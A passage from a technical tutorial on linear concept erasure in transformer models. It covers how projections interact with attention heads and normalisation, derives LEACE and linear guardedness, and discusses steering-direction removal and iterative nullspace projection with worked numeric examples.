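W_O Q = P W_O.

W_O Q can only produce vectors in the column space of W_O, the set of vectors the head can write. A Q satisfying W_O Q = P W_O therefore exists exactly when P maps that column space into itself. In that case, each column of P W_O equals W_O times some vector, and those vectors form the columns of Q. If the columns of W_O are linearly independent, Q is also a projection, because W_O Q² = P W_O Q = P² W_O = P W_O = W_O Q then implies Q² = Q.

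P = I − fgᵀ maps a vector u that the head can write to u − (gᵀu)f. The head can write this result only if it can also write (gᵀu)f. So either f lies in the column space of W_O, or g is perpendicular to that space, in which case gᵀu is always 0 and P removes nothing. If f lies in the column space, then f = W_O φ for some φ, and the matrix is Q = I − φ(W_Oᵀg)ᵀ. In the example, φ = (1, 0), so Q sets the first entry of the value vector to zero and the output is (0, 0, 2), the same as under P.

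Q can also match the input placement, which requires Q W_V = W_V P. By similar reasoning, such a Q exists when W_V f = 0 or when g is a linear combination of the rows of W_V. In the example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 0) satisfies this equation and turns the value vector (3, 2) into (1, 0).

A head of width 128 in a stream of width 4,096 can write only to a 128-dimensional subspace. A random direction has about 3% of its squared length in that subspace, so f will rarely lie in it exactly, though a head that specialises in number may come closer. When f lies partly outside the subspace, P can turn the head's output into a vector the head cannot write. For example, with the same W_O but f = g = (0.6, 0.8, 0), the head writes (1, 0, 1) when r = (1, 1), and P turns this into (0.64, −0.48, 1). The head cannot write the −0.48 in coordinate 2.

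Projecting out W_Oᵀg inside the head can still bring the reading gᵀu to zero. In this example, the projection sets the first entry of r to zero, leaving (0, 0, 1). This subtracts a vector of length 1 from the output, while P subtracts one of length 0.6, so the edit inside the head removes more than necessary.

Together, a layer's heads can often write any direction, because their combined output matrix is usually square and may be invertible. When it is invertible, a matrix applied to all the heads' weighted sums together can reproduce the effect of P exactly. This matrix generally mixes the heads, so it has to act after each head has taken its weighted sum. Applied to the value vectors, it would combine one head's values with another head's attention weights.

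He, Zhang and Yan (2026), in *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, compared two edits. The first removed, inside the heads, the part of the weighted sum that lay along the current token's own value vector. The second removed, from the attention output, the part along the token's residual stream vector. In Qwen3-0.6B, the edit inside the heads changed the attention output by 49% of its length, compared with 25% for the edit on the output. But in the larger Qwen3-1.7B, the edit inside the heads disturbed next-word prediction less than the edit on the output did.

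That result held only when He and colleagues left each token's contribution to its own sum unedited. Average accuracy on seven benchmarks then fell from 61.6% to 60.1%, but it fell to 53.4% when they edited that contribution too. These figures show that the size of an edit is a poor guide to its effect. They do not show how erasing a concept would affect accuracy, because the edits remove a different direction at every token, which also means no single matrix could replace W_O. Some image generators also use projections on value vectors, as in *To Erase, or Not to Erase* (2026).

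### Clearing what the stream already holds

Projecting the attention output affects only what the layer adds. Since gᵀP = 0,

gᵀ(x + P·attn(x)) = gᵀx.

The addition leaves the number coordinate unchanged, so it still contains whatever the embedding and earlier layers put there. In the table, the verb's number coordinate stays at 1.

A head can clear this old content by adding its negative. Suppose it attends only to its own token, with weight 1, and W_O W_V = −(I − P). It then writes −(I − P)x, and the stream becomes

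x − (I − P)x = Px.

To remove a single direction, set one row of W_V to gᵀ, the matching column of W_O to −f, and the rest of both matrices to zero. The head then reads the coordinate and writes back −f times that coordinate. Each additional direction needs its own row and column. The rank of I − P equals the number of directions removed, and the rank of W_O W_V cannot exceed the head's width, so a head of width 64 can remove at most 64 directions.

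Softmax gives every visible token some weight, so the clearing is only approximate unless the token can attend only to itself. If the verb puts 0.9 of its weight on itself and 0.1 on the noun, the head subtracts 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 from a coordinate of 1 and leaves −0.1. The error shrinks quickly as the token's own score rises above the others. With 1,000 visible tokens, a lead of 10 in the dot product gives the token a weight of about 0.957 on itself, and a lead of 20 raises that above 0.99999.

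The other heads in the layer run in parallel with the clearing head, so it cannot remove what they add. Folding P into their output matrices projects their contributions too, and the total is then Px + P·(other heads), the same as projecting the whole stream.

Folding P into the clearing head's own output matrix would be a mistake, since P(I − P) = 0 and the head would write nothing. Trained models may also contain clearing heads. The heads that Elhage and colleagues suspect of clearing space attend mainly to the present token, and their W_O W_V has large negative eigenvalues. The matrix −(I − P) fits this description, with an eigenvalue of −1 for each direction it clears. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) reports trained heads that write the negative of an earlier head's output. If such a head would have cancelled a number coordinate of 2, projecting the layer's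 whole output leaves the 2 in place, so the stream contains more of the concept than it would have without the eraser.

Normalisation is another obstacle, because in most models a head reads a rescaled copy of x. If normalisation halves the vector, a head built to subtract the number coordinate subtracts only half of it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, avoid this in a theoretical construction where later steps of a calculation have to reuse the same parts of the stream. They store information as vectors of length one, which a layer can read back exactly after normalisation, and a feed-forward layer then writes the negative. For other vectors, they repeat the layer that made the original contribution, giving it the same input but reversing the signs of all its outputs. Both methods rely on a mask, which standard transformers lack, that lets each layer normalise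 only selected coordinates.

### Attention weights, MLPs and other tokens

Unless P is applied to the whole residual stream before the layer, the projections considered so far don't change the queries and keys. Number can therefore still affect where a head attends, even when no value vector contains it.

Suppose a head attends more to plural nouns. In "the keys to the cabinet" it gives the first noun a weight of 0.9 and the second 0.1, while in "the key to the cabinets" the weights are reversed. Let u₁ and u₂ be what the two nouns contribute after P has removed number from their values. The head outputs 0.9u₁ + 0.1u₂ in the first case and 0.1u₁ + 0.9u₂ in the second. If u₁ and u₂ differ in a consistent way, for example because they encode the nouns' positions, a probe at the verb can be used to detect which noun is plural. Projecting the output doesn't help, because the difference between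 the two cases, 0.8(u₁ − u₂), need not have any component along f.

Adhikari measured how much a head's routing can matter in a tiny model with two layers of one head each, which solved the name-repetition task described earlier. Subtracting the first layer's output from the input to the second layer's query matrix lowered accuracy by about 100%. Doing the same for the value matrix lowered it by about 93%, and for the key matrix by about 27%. Subtracting a layer's whole output is much cruder than erasing one concept, but the query result shows that a model can depend heavily on information that never enters a value vector at that layer.

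A projection folded into W_O does not restrict what an MLP writes, so an MLP that computes grammatical number from other features can also write it back along f right after the attention layer. If P is applied only at the verb, the noun keeps its number, and an attention head in the next layer can copy it to the verb again.

Erasing from the whole residual stream at every token blocks more of these routes, but only at one depth. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to remove the spatial extent of the observed object from every token in the output of a transformer's first block. Immediately after the next attention layer, a new probe explained 90.9% of the variance in spatial extent, compared with 91.2% in the unedited model. This is probably because attention combines tokens with weights that depend on them nonlinearly, and a linear eraser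 that acts on each vector separately does not control the combinations.

The edit damaged other information, even though the target came back. At the end of the encoder, a probe for redshift explained 86.5% of the variance, down from 91.8% without an eraser and 90.8% with a control eraser. *LEACE* proposes erasing at every layer, in order, because each edit changes the vectors that later layers receive.

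### Normalisation after the projection

An orthogonal projection shortens any vector that has a component in the removed subspace. The next LayerNorm or RMSNorm then divides by a smaller number, which makes the remaining components larger. RMSNorm divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates, while LayerNorm subtracts their mean first.

If x = (3, 1, 1, 1) and coordinate 1 encodes number, the root mean square of x is √(12/4) = 1.73, so RMSNorm turns each of the other coordinates into 0.58. After P removes number, the vector is (0, 1, 1, 1), its root mean square is 0.87, and the other coordinates become 1.15. The next layer therefore receives them at twice their former size, even though P left them unchanged. If the removed component makes up a share ρ of the squared length, the rest grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − ρ), which is 2 in this example (ρ = 75%) but only 1.005 when ρ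 is 1%. An oblique projection can have the opposite effect because it can lengthen the vector.

LayerNorm's centring can make the number coordinate nonzero again. For example, it turns (0, 1, 1, 1) into (−0.75, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) before dividing. The new value depends only on the remaining coordinates, so it restores no information about number. The reading stays at zero if the entries of g sum to zero.

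The order of projection and normalisation matters most when the projection P is applied to the attention block's input, because W_V reads a vector that the model has already normalised. In a four-dimensional example where the first coordinate encodes grammatical number and P sets it to zero, applying P after RMSNorm turns (3, 1, 1, 1) into (0, 0.58, 0.58, 0.58) and (0, 1, 1, 1) into (0, 1.15, 1.15, 1.15). The vector that had the large number coordinate can still be identified because it is now shorter. Applying P before RMSNorm would make the two results identical. If singular and plural are encoded as −3 and 3, their lengths match in either order, and applying P after RMSNorm preserves only the information that number is present.

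Most normalisation layers also multiply each coordinate by a learned weight. This changes the direction of f, so an eraser placed after the layer has to use the new direction. The change can be substantial. In one layer of GPT-2 medium, Katz and Belinkov found that normalisation moved a vector away from function words such as "the" and towards content words.

Rescaling can also hide the effect of an edit on the model's output. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied what happens when researchers replace the output of a whole head. They looked at the logit, the score a model gives to a possible next token before turning scores into probabilities. For a head whose output affects nothing but the final normalisation, the change in the correct token's logit is

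(S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's own contribution,

where S and S′ are the normalisation's divisors before and after the edit. Suppose the original logit is 10 and the edit removes a contribution of 0.5. If S/S′ = 1.02, the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. If S/S′ = 1.06, it rises by 0.07, and removing a helpful head appears to improve the prediction.

Rushing and Nanda edited one head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, and examined the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The ratio exceeded 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. They estimated that rescaling might account for 30% of self-repair, the tendency of later parts of a model to compensate for a missing component. Erasing one direction causes rescaling in the same way, but the effect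 should generally be smaller because erasing a direction usually shortens the stream less than removing a whole head's output.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) separates rescaling from other kinds of compensation by recording the normalisation divisors in an intact run of GPT-2 small and reusing them after the edit. With the divisors fixed, the contribution of the heads known to take over when the main ones are missing still grew by 81% of the usual amount. The same method would also measure how much of the change after a concept erasure comes from the missing concept and how much from normalisation enlarging everything else.

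## Which directions carry a concept: linear guardedness and LEACE

So far we have assumed that the feature direction f is known. In practice, researchers must use labeled activations from a model to find which directions to remove. *LEACE* solves this problem for linear predictors. The directions to remove are the differences between the classes' average activations, and a formula gives the smallest edit that removes them.

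### Linear guardedness

Suppose each vector x has a label Z, which is one of k classes, such as noun, verb and adjective. A linear predictor computes one score per class, η(x) = Ax + a, and a loss function measures how badly the scores fit the true label. If A = 0, the predictor is constant. It gives every vector the same scores, which can at best reflect how common each class is. The vectors linearly guard Z if, for every loss that is convex in the scores, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant predictor. A loss is convex if its value at an average of several score vectors is never above the average of their losses. Cross-entropy, which logistic regression minimises, and squared error are both convex.

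This definition covers infinitely many predictors and losses, but the vectors satisfy it exactly when every class has the same mean vector, which is easy to check. Let p_i be the share of vectors in class i, μ_i the mean of those vectors, and μ the mean of all vectors.

**Equal means imply guardedness.** By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. Since η is linear, the average score in class i is Aμ_i + a. Therefore

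expected loss ≥ Σ_i p_i L(Aμ_i + a, i).

If every μ_i equals μ, the right-hand side is the expected loss of a predictor that always outputs Aμ + a. So for every linear predictor, some constant predictor does at least as well.

**Guardedness implies equal means.** It is enough to consider cross-entropy. The predictor turns its scores into probabilities q_i, and the loss is −log of the probability of the correct class. The derivative of this loss with respect to score i is q_i − Z_i, where Z_i is 1 if the vector belongs to class i and 0 otherwise. The best constant predictor has q_i = p_i. If the vectors guard Z, no small change to A can improve on it, so the derivative of the expected loss with respect to row i of A must be zero:

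E[(p_i − Z_i)x] = p_iμ − p_iμ_i = 0.

Since p_i is positive, μ_i = μ. If the two means differed, adding a small multiple of μ_i − μ to row i would lower the loss.

The same condition can be written as a covariance. With one-hot labels, Z is the list (Z_1, …, Z_k), and column i of Σ_XZ is

E[xZ_i] − E[x]E[Z_i] = p_i(μ_i − μ).

So Σ_XZ = 0 exactly when all the class means are equal. The k columns of Σ_XZ add up to zero, so they span at most k − 1 dimensions. *LEACE* therefore removes 17 dimensions to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT. With two classes, the only direction to remove is the difference of means δ = μ_1 − μ_0.

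A linear rule can still classify well when the two classes have equal means, because the error rate is not a convex loss. For example, suppose one class has ten vectors with the value 0, and the other has nine with the value 1 and one with −9. Both means are 0, so logistic regression and least squares learn nothing, yet a threshold at 0.5 classifies 19 of the 20 vectors correctly. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) points out this sensitivity to outliers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar warning about AUROC, the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other. In the example, the AUROC is 0.9.

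### The condition on the eraser

For an affine eraser x → Px + b, the covariance with the label after the edit is

Cov(Px + b, Z) = PΣ_XZ.

The edited vectors therefore linearly guard Z if and only if PΣ_XZ = 0, regardless of the constant b. With two classes, the condition is Pδ = 0.

This looks like the earlier condition Pf = 0, but δ need not be a multiple of f. If x is a sum of feature directions, δ contains every feature whose average strength differs between the classes. Suppose the biographies of men in a dataset mention surgery more often than those of women, so that δ = f_gender + 0.3f_surgery. Then Pδ = 0 gives

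P f_gender = −0.3 P f_surgery.

Unless P also removes the surgery direction, the gender direction remains after the edit. It now points opposite to what is left of the surgery direction, and the two cancel on average. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) makes the related point that LEACE minimises the overall change to the vectors without assuming that a particular unrelated task can still be done afterwards.

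### Deriving the smallest edit

Many matrices satisfy PΣ_XZ = 0, including the zero matrix, which erases everything. LEACE is the affine eraser that satisfies the condition with the smallest mean squared change, E‖Px + b − x‖².

The constant b is easy to find. The mean squared change equals the variance of the change plus the squared length of its average, and b affects only the average. Setting the average to zero gives b = μ − Pμ, so the eraser is

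x → μ + P(x − μ)

and leaves the overall mean where it was.

Finding P is easier after whitening. Let Σ_XX be the covariance matrix of x, and let W = Σ_XX^(−1/2). The coordinates of u = W(x − μ) are then uncorrelated, and each has variance 1. If we write P as BW, then P(x − μ) = Bu. Since x − μ = W⁻¹u, the edit changes the vector by (B − W⁻¹)u. Because u has mean zero and identity covariance, the mean squared length of this change is the sum of the squared entries of B − W⁻¹.

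The condition PΣ_XZ = 0 becomes B(WΣ_XZ) = 0, which requires each row of B to be perpendicular to the columns of WΣ_XZ. We therefore want, for each row of W⁻¹, the closest vector that is perpendicular to those columns. An orthogonal projection gives this vector. If P_{WΣ} is the orthogonal projection onto the column space of WΣ_XZ, then B = W⁻¹(I − P_{WΣ}), and multiplying by W gives

P = I − W⁻¹P_{WΣ}W.

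If the data do not vary at all in some direction, as happens after LayerNorm's centring, Σ_XX has no inverse. W is then the pseudoinverse of Σ_XX^(1/2), and W⁺, the pseudoinverse of W, replaces W⁻¹:

P = I − W⁺P_{WΣ}W.

Directions without variance pass through unchanged. In geometric terms, LEACE has three steps:

1. Whiten the centred vectors with W.
2. Project orthogonally onto the subspace perpendicular to the columns of WΣ_XZ.
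3. Undo the whitening and add the mean back.

With two classes and an invertible Σ_XX, the matrix reduces to

P = I − δgᵀ, where g = Σ_XX⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ_XX⁻¹δ).

The vector g points along the weights of the least-squares probe for Z, scaled so that gᵀδ = 1. LEACE thus has the same form as the oblique eraser I − fgᵀ. It measures the concept with the best linear probe and subtracts the result along the difference of means.

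### Why the same solution is optimal for every inner product

Squared length weights every direction equally, although later layers may be more sensitive to some directions than to others. A more general measure of a change v is vᵀMv, where the matrix M sets the weights and vᵀMv is never negative. *LEACE* proves that the same P minimises all of these measures.

This is because, in coordinates where M is diagonal, the total error is a weighted sum of the errors in the separate coordinates. The error in each coordinate depends on only one row of P, and the condition PΣ_XZ = 0 also applies to each row separately. Each row can therefore be optimized on its own, and its best solution does not depend on the weights.

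This is useful when the rest of the network stays fixed. If a neuron's input is hᵀx, the edit changes it to hᵀPx plus a constant. For every h, this is the closest approximation to the original input, in mean squared error, among linear functions of x that are uncorrelated with Z, so no other affine eraser that guards Z changes the input less. The guarantee covers only the input, because a small change there could still have a large effect after a nonlinearity.

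The optimal P is usually oblique because PΣ_XZ = 0 restricts only the null space and leaves the range free. With two classes, P is orthogonal only when δ is an eigenvector of Σ_XX, that is, when the component along δ is uncorrelated with everything perpendicular to it. Otherwise, the perpendicular components help predict the component along δ, and LEACE uses them to partly reconstruct it without restoring any linear information about Z.

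### A worked example with four points

*LEACE* gives an example of this filling-in. Let X₁ and Z be independent, each equal to 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let X₂ = X₁ + Z. The four equally likely points (X₁, X₂) are (1, 2), (1, 0), (−1, 0) and (−1, −2), with labels Z = 1, −1, 1 and −1.

All the means are zero. X₁ has variance 1, X₂ has variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so Σ_XX has rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). The covariance with Z is 0 for X₁ and 1 for X₂, so Σ_XZ = (0, 1).

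The square root of Σ_XX is 1/√5 times the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 3), as squaring it confirms. Its inverse W is 1/√5 times the matrix with rows (3, −1) and (−1, 2). Hence WΣ_XZ = (−1, 2)/√5, which has length 1. The projection P_{WΣ} is this vector times its transpose, or one fifth of the matrix with rows (1, −2) and (−2, 4). Multiplying by W⁻¹ on the left and W on the right gives a matrix with rows (0, 0) and (−1, 1). Subtracting this from the identity gives

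P = [[1, 0], [1, 0]].

LEACE therefore keeps X₁ and replaces X₂ with X₁, the best estimate of X₂ from the information unrelated to Z. The orthogonal eraser sets X₂ to zero.

| Point | Z | Orthogonal eraser | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Mean squared change | | 2 | 1 |

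The orthogonal eraser moves two of the points by 2 and leaves the others in place, so its mean squared change is (4 + 0 + 0 + 4)/4 = 2. LEACE moves every point by 1, so its mean squared change is 1. Both erasers remove all information about Z here because X₁ is independent of Z, but in general they remove only linear information.

LEACE also lengthens the point (1, 0), which an orthogonal projection could not do. When the researchers applied LEACE at every layer of language models, the vectors at some layers grew without limit and the models produced invalid outputs. They now check whether P would increase the total variance of the vectors. If it would, they replace P with αP + (1 − α)Q, where Q is an orthogonal eraser and α is chosen to keep the total variance the same. The mixture still guards Z, because PΣ_XZ and QΣ_XZ are both 0, and so is any weighted average of them. In exact arithmetic,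 LEACE never increases the total variance of the data used to fit it, so numerical error in the estimated matrices is a plausible cause of the growth.

### Simpler methods that meet the condition

Three earlier methods also satisfy PΣ_XZ = 0, though their inventors had not proved that this blocks every linear predictor. All three use orthogonal projections, so they generally change the vectors more than LEACE does.

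Mean projection, introduced by Haghighatkhah and colleagues, removes δ orthogonally, or k − 1 differences of means when there are k classes. In the four-point example, it is the orthogonal eraser with a cost of 2. Haghighatkhah and colleagues also propose replacing each mean with a Tukey median, a central point chosen so that every half-space containing it holds many of the data points. Any linear classifier must then make at least a certain number of errors after the projection, even if the data has outliers. However, Tukey medians take a lot of computation in high dimensions, and projecting with them generally leaves the class means unequal, so the vectors do not linearly guard Z.

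Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) propose spectral attribute removal (SAL) in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*. SAL computes the singular value decomposition of the covariance matrix Σ_XZ, which gives perpendicular directions in x ordered by how strongly they covary with Z, and projects out the first few. It guards Z if it removes every direction with a nonzero singular value, but Shao and colleagues choose how many to remove with a threshold, which can leave some covariance behind. With two classes and centred data, only one direction has a nonzero singular value, and SAL is the same as mean projection.

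In their test on GloVe word vectors, however, removing one direction left a linear classifier of gender association at 100% accuracy, and removing two lowered it to 50.2%. This is probably because the vectors were not centred. The strongest direction would then follow the overall mean, which is the same for both classes, and the second would capture the difference between the classes.

Fair PCA, described in *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (2023), combines erasure with compression. Ordinary principal component analysis keeps the few directions in which the data vary most. Fair PCA does the same but considers only directions perpendicular to δ, so the groups have equal means after compression. If it keeps all d − 1 of these directions, it retains the same information as mean projection. Keeping fewer also discards information unrelated to Z.

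### Removing a steering direction

Steering changes a model's behaviour by editing its activations along a concept's direction. For this direction, researchers often use the difference of means, scaled to a unit vector s. To suppress the concept, they apply the orthogonal projection I − ssᵀ, as Bolukbasi and colleagues did with word vectors.

*MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that this common recipe is identical to LEACE when the activations have mean zero and are white (Σ_XX = I). In that case, W is the identity and Σ_XZ is a multiple of s, so P_{WΣ} = ssᵀ and b = 0. The LEACE formula then reduces to I − ssᵀ.

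Real activations are rarely white. Removing s from non-white activations still guards Z, because I − ssᵀ maps the difference of means to zero, but the edit is usually larger than necessary. If the activations are not centred, the projection also subtracts the mean's component along s, (sᵀμ)s, from every vector, which shifts the input to later layers.

Gaintseva and colleagues also extend the formula from erasing a concept to switching it. Subtracting twice the component along s, x − 2(sᵀx)s, reverses the sign of the covariance with Z instead of setting it to zero. The corresponding LEACE formula is

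P = I − 2W⁺P_{WΣ}W.

This swaps the two classes in both directions. When they used it to turn horses into motorcycles in the image generator SDXL, the images for motorcycle prompts also changed, and a score for how well they matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to 53.3. Their own method, MidSteer, requires the edited vectors to covary with the source concept as the original vectors did with the target concept. It turned horses into motorcycles about as well and left the motorcycle score at 70.7. If the target is a constant, so that its covariance with the vectors is zero, MidSteer reduces to LEACE.

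They also edited the attention outputs of every layer in Llama-2-7B-chat, a model from 2023, to replace toxicity with helpfulness. The edit used five times the normal strength for erasure, and another language model rated from 0 to 10 how well unrelated concepts survived:

| Edit | Toxicity score | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.371 | 8.46 |
| Plain steering | 0.380 | 3.11 |
| Switching with LEACE | 0.346 | 8.47 |
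| MidSteer | 0.281 | 8.48 |

Unlike LEACE switching, plain steering ignores the mean and covariance of the activations. This is the main difference between them, so the gap between 3.11 and 8.47 suggests that whitening prevents a lot of collateral damage. The benefit is probably smaller at the normal strength for erasure, since plain steering at strength 3 still scored 8.45 on unrelated concepts.

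Whitening requires an estimate of the full covariance matrix. Gaintseva and colleagues used 50,000 general samples for this, but only about 1,000 to estimate each concept's covariance with the activations. They update the covariance batch by batch without storing the activations. This took less than half an hour for a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. They can then fold the edit into the attention block's output matrix and bias.

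### Using known labels

LEACE needs labels to fit P, but not afterwards. If the label of every new vector is also available, a smaller edit is possible. *LEACE* derives it by regressing x on Z and keeping the residual:

x − Σ_XZΣ_ZZ⁺(Z − E[Z]).

For one-hot labels, this is x − μ_i + μ for a vector x in class i, where μ_i is the class mean and μ is the overall mean. Every vector in a class shifts by the same amount, which moves the class mean to the overall mean.

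With two classes, the mean squared change under ordinary LEACE is 1/R² times as large, where R² is the share of the variance in Z that a linear regression on x explains. Ordinary LEACE estimates the label from x, and a poorer estimate requires a larger edit. If R² is 0.5, for example, the mean squared change is twice as large. In the four-point example, X₂ − X₁ equals Z exactly, so R² is 1 and both versions give the same result.

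The smaller edit can make the concept easier for a nonlinear classifier to predict. Suppose a feature is always 0 or 1 and its average is 0.4 in one class and 0.6 in the other. Shifting both averages to 0.5 changes the values in the first class to 0.1 and 1.1, and those in the second to −0.1 and 0.9. Each value now identifies its class, although the original feature only weakly predicted it. A single affine map cannot separate the classes this way because it maps equal vectors to equal outputs.

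He and colleagues observed such an increase with a method for medical images that also subtracts the regression on known labels. They used chest X-rays and tried to hide whether the patient had a chest tube. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a small neural network predicted the tube better from the edited vectors than from the unedited ones, raising AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142 depending on the image model.

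### Continuous concepts

The condition PΣ_XZ = 0 and the LEACE formula also apply when Z is a number, such as a galaxy's size, or a list of numbers. The guarantee then covers only squared error. After erasure, linear regression can't predict Z better than always guessing its average, but a linear predictor trained with a different loss might.

Erasing a concept that takes many numbers to describe can remove every direction in an embedding. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) considers erasing one embedding from another. If the matrix of covariances between them, Σ_XZ, is square and invertible, the condition PΣ_XZ = 0 forces P to be zero, so no direction of the first embedding survives. This happens even when some of the covariances are small, because a weak correlation requires removing a whole dimension, just as a strong one does.

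### What the guarantee does not cover

Linear guardedness concerns linear predictors and the class means of one set of vectors. A nonlinear classifier can use other differences between classes, such as how widely each one spreads around the shared mean. However, *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* notes that if the classes are Gaussian with the same covariance, equalising their means makes the distributions identical, so no classifier can tell them apart.

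#### New data

The means are equal only in the sample used to fit the eraser. In new data from the same source, estimation error leaves a small difference. He and colleagues calculate that, for a strong signal, the squared length of this difference after whitening is proportional to d/n, where d is the width of the vectors and n is the number of examples, so doubling the sample halves it.

They tested this on photographs of faces by using LEACE to erase attributes such as high cheekbones from the vectors of four image models. Across 85 pairs of attributes, a linear probe trained and tested on the photographs used to fit LEACE had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, which is chance. On new photographs, linear probes averaged between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the model, while small neural networks averaged between 0.863 and 0.903. The 0.5 follows from the algebra of LEACE, so it is not evidence that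 the erasure works on new photographs.

#### Subgroups

Two classes can have equal means overall but different means within every subgroup. Suppose a gender direction is (1, 1) in English texts and (1, −1) in French ones, and the data contain equal amounts of each. The overall difference of means lies along (1, 0), so the eraser removes the first coordinate. The second coordinate still differs by gender within each language, but the differences have opposite signs and cancel in the combined data.

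He and colleagues prove that if the edited vectors still linearly encode something correlated with the concept, some linear information about the concept must remain within at least one subgroup. In their X-ray data, 88% of images with a chest tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. If a linear score is 1 higher for a collapsed lung, with or without a tube, the diagnosis alone would make the average score 0.77 higher for images with a tube. The two averages can be equal only if images with a tube score 0.77 lower than images without one that have the same diagnosis. Anyone who knows the diagnosis can then use the score to predict whether there is a tube.

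He and colleagues confirmed this after fitting LEACE on the same vectors they tested, so that sampling error could not explain the result. Within the two diagnosis groups, a logistic regression predicted the tube with AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530. Their variant of LEACE, which removes the difference of means within each group, lowered these to 0.502 and 0.483. It intentionally leaves the overall correlation between tube and diagnosis in place.

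Small subgroups make this variant less reliable on new data. Only about 100 training images showed a tube without a collapsed lung, while each vector had 768 dimensions. On new images in that group, the logistic regression had an AUROC of 0.651 after the variant and 0.608 after ordinary LEACE. Other methods, such as SPLINCE, instead add a constraint to protect a correlated task.

#### Pooled tokens and changing models

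Researchers often average the vectors of all tokens in an input before fitting an eraser. The guarantee then applies to the average, not to each token. If one token has the value Z in some coordinate and another has −Z, the two cancel in the average, but a probe can still read Z exactly from either token. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* averaged tokens this way. Before LEACE, a linear probe on the average explained 90.3% of the variance in spatial extent, and afterward it explained none. The erasure held only for the average, so the next attention layer could recover the information from individual tokens, and in that model it did.

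An eraser also applies only to the model that produced its fitting data. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) warns that an encoder trained further after the projection is fixed can move private information into directions that the projection keeps. The paper therefore refits its projections every five epochs on vectors collected during training.

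## Classifier tests on frozen embeddings: iterative nullspace projection and its successors

Most tests of erasers use stored vectors, which researchers collect by running texts or images through a model once and saving one vector for each. They fit an eraser, edit the vectors and train a new classifier to predict the concept from them. The classifier's accuracy shows how much of the concept is still readable. A second task, such as predicting a person's profession, shows how much else the edit removed. The model never runs on the edited vectors, so these tests don't measure how its later layers would respond.

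The test needs a newly trained classifier, because an old one can fail while the information is still there. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022) trained BERT to predict professions while hiding gender from a second classifier trained alongside it. By the end, the second classifier's accuracy was close to chance, but new classifiers trained on the resulting vectors recovered gender with more than 99% accuracy.

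The choice of data also matters, because a linear probe always scores at chance on the vectors used to fit LEACE. He and colleagues therefore divided the people in their datasets into three separate groups. They fitted the eraser on one group, trained the attribute classifiers on another, and scored them on the third. Even then, a chance result applies only to the kind of classifier tested.

### The INLP algorithm

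Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) builds an eraser by repeating this test. Whenever a new linear classifier can still find the concept, the algorithm removes the directions that the classifier uses:

1. Start with P = I.
2. Train a linear classifier, with weight matrix W, to predict Z from the edited vectors Px.
3. Compute the orthogonal projection onto the null space of W. With two classes and a unit weight vector w, this is I − wwᵀ.
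4. Multiply P on the left by this projection.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds or when the classifier does no better than guessing the most common class.

With more than two classes, W has one row per class, so a single round can remove several directions.

A product of projections is not always a projection. For example, projecting (1, 0) onto the horizontal axis and then onto the diagonal gives (0.5, 0.5). Applying the same pair again gives (0.25, 0.25), so the product fails the test P² = P. INLP avoids this because each new weight vector is perpendicular to the earlier ones. After the first round, every training vector is perpendicular to w₁. Gradient descent on a linear classifier changes the weights by adding multiples of training vectors, so if the weights start at zero, w₂ is a combination of those vectors and is also perpendicular to w₁. For unit vectors,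 it follows that

(I − w₂w₂ᵀ)(I − w₁w₁ᵀ) = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ,

which is the orthogonal projection that removes the plane spanned by w₁ and w₂. The same argument extends to any number of rounds.

In practice, rounding errors build up in a long product. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore store the orthogonal projection R_i onto the row space of each W_i (the span of its rows) and use the identity

N(W₁) ∩ … ∩ N(W_n) = N(R₁ + … + R_n),

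where N stands for the null space. If every W_i sends x to zero, so does every R_i, and so does their sum. Conversely, if the sum sends x to zero, then

0 = xᵀ(R₁ + … + R_n)x = ‖R₁x‖² + … + ‖R_nx‖²,

so every term must be zero. In each round, they compute P afresh as the orthogonal projection onto this null space. The result is a true projection even when the weight vectors are not exactly perpendicular. *TEMPER* (2026), a paper on face recognition, does the same job by stacking the weight matrices from all rounds, finding an orthonormal basis Q for their rows and setting P = I − QQᵀ.

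Ravfogel and colleagues also bound how much each round can change the distances between embeddings. Projecting out a unit vector w shortens the distance between two vectors by at most the difference between their components along w. Two words with the same component along w therefore stay the same distance apart, but this preserves distances between words of similar gender only if w encodes gender and little else.

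### INLP on the four-point example

In the earlier four-point LEACE example, Z = X₂ − X₁, so least squares finds the weight vector (−1, 1), which classifies every point correctly. A support vector machine (SVM), which separates two classes by the widest possible gap, finds the same direction.

Projecting out (−1, 1) moves all four points onto the diagonal:

| Point | Z | After one round |
|---|---|---|
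| (1, 2) | 1 | (1.5, 1.5) |
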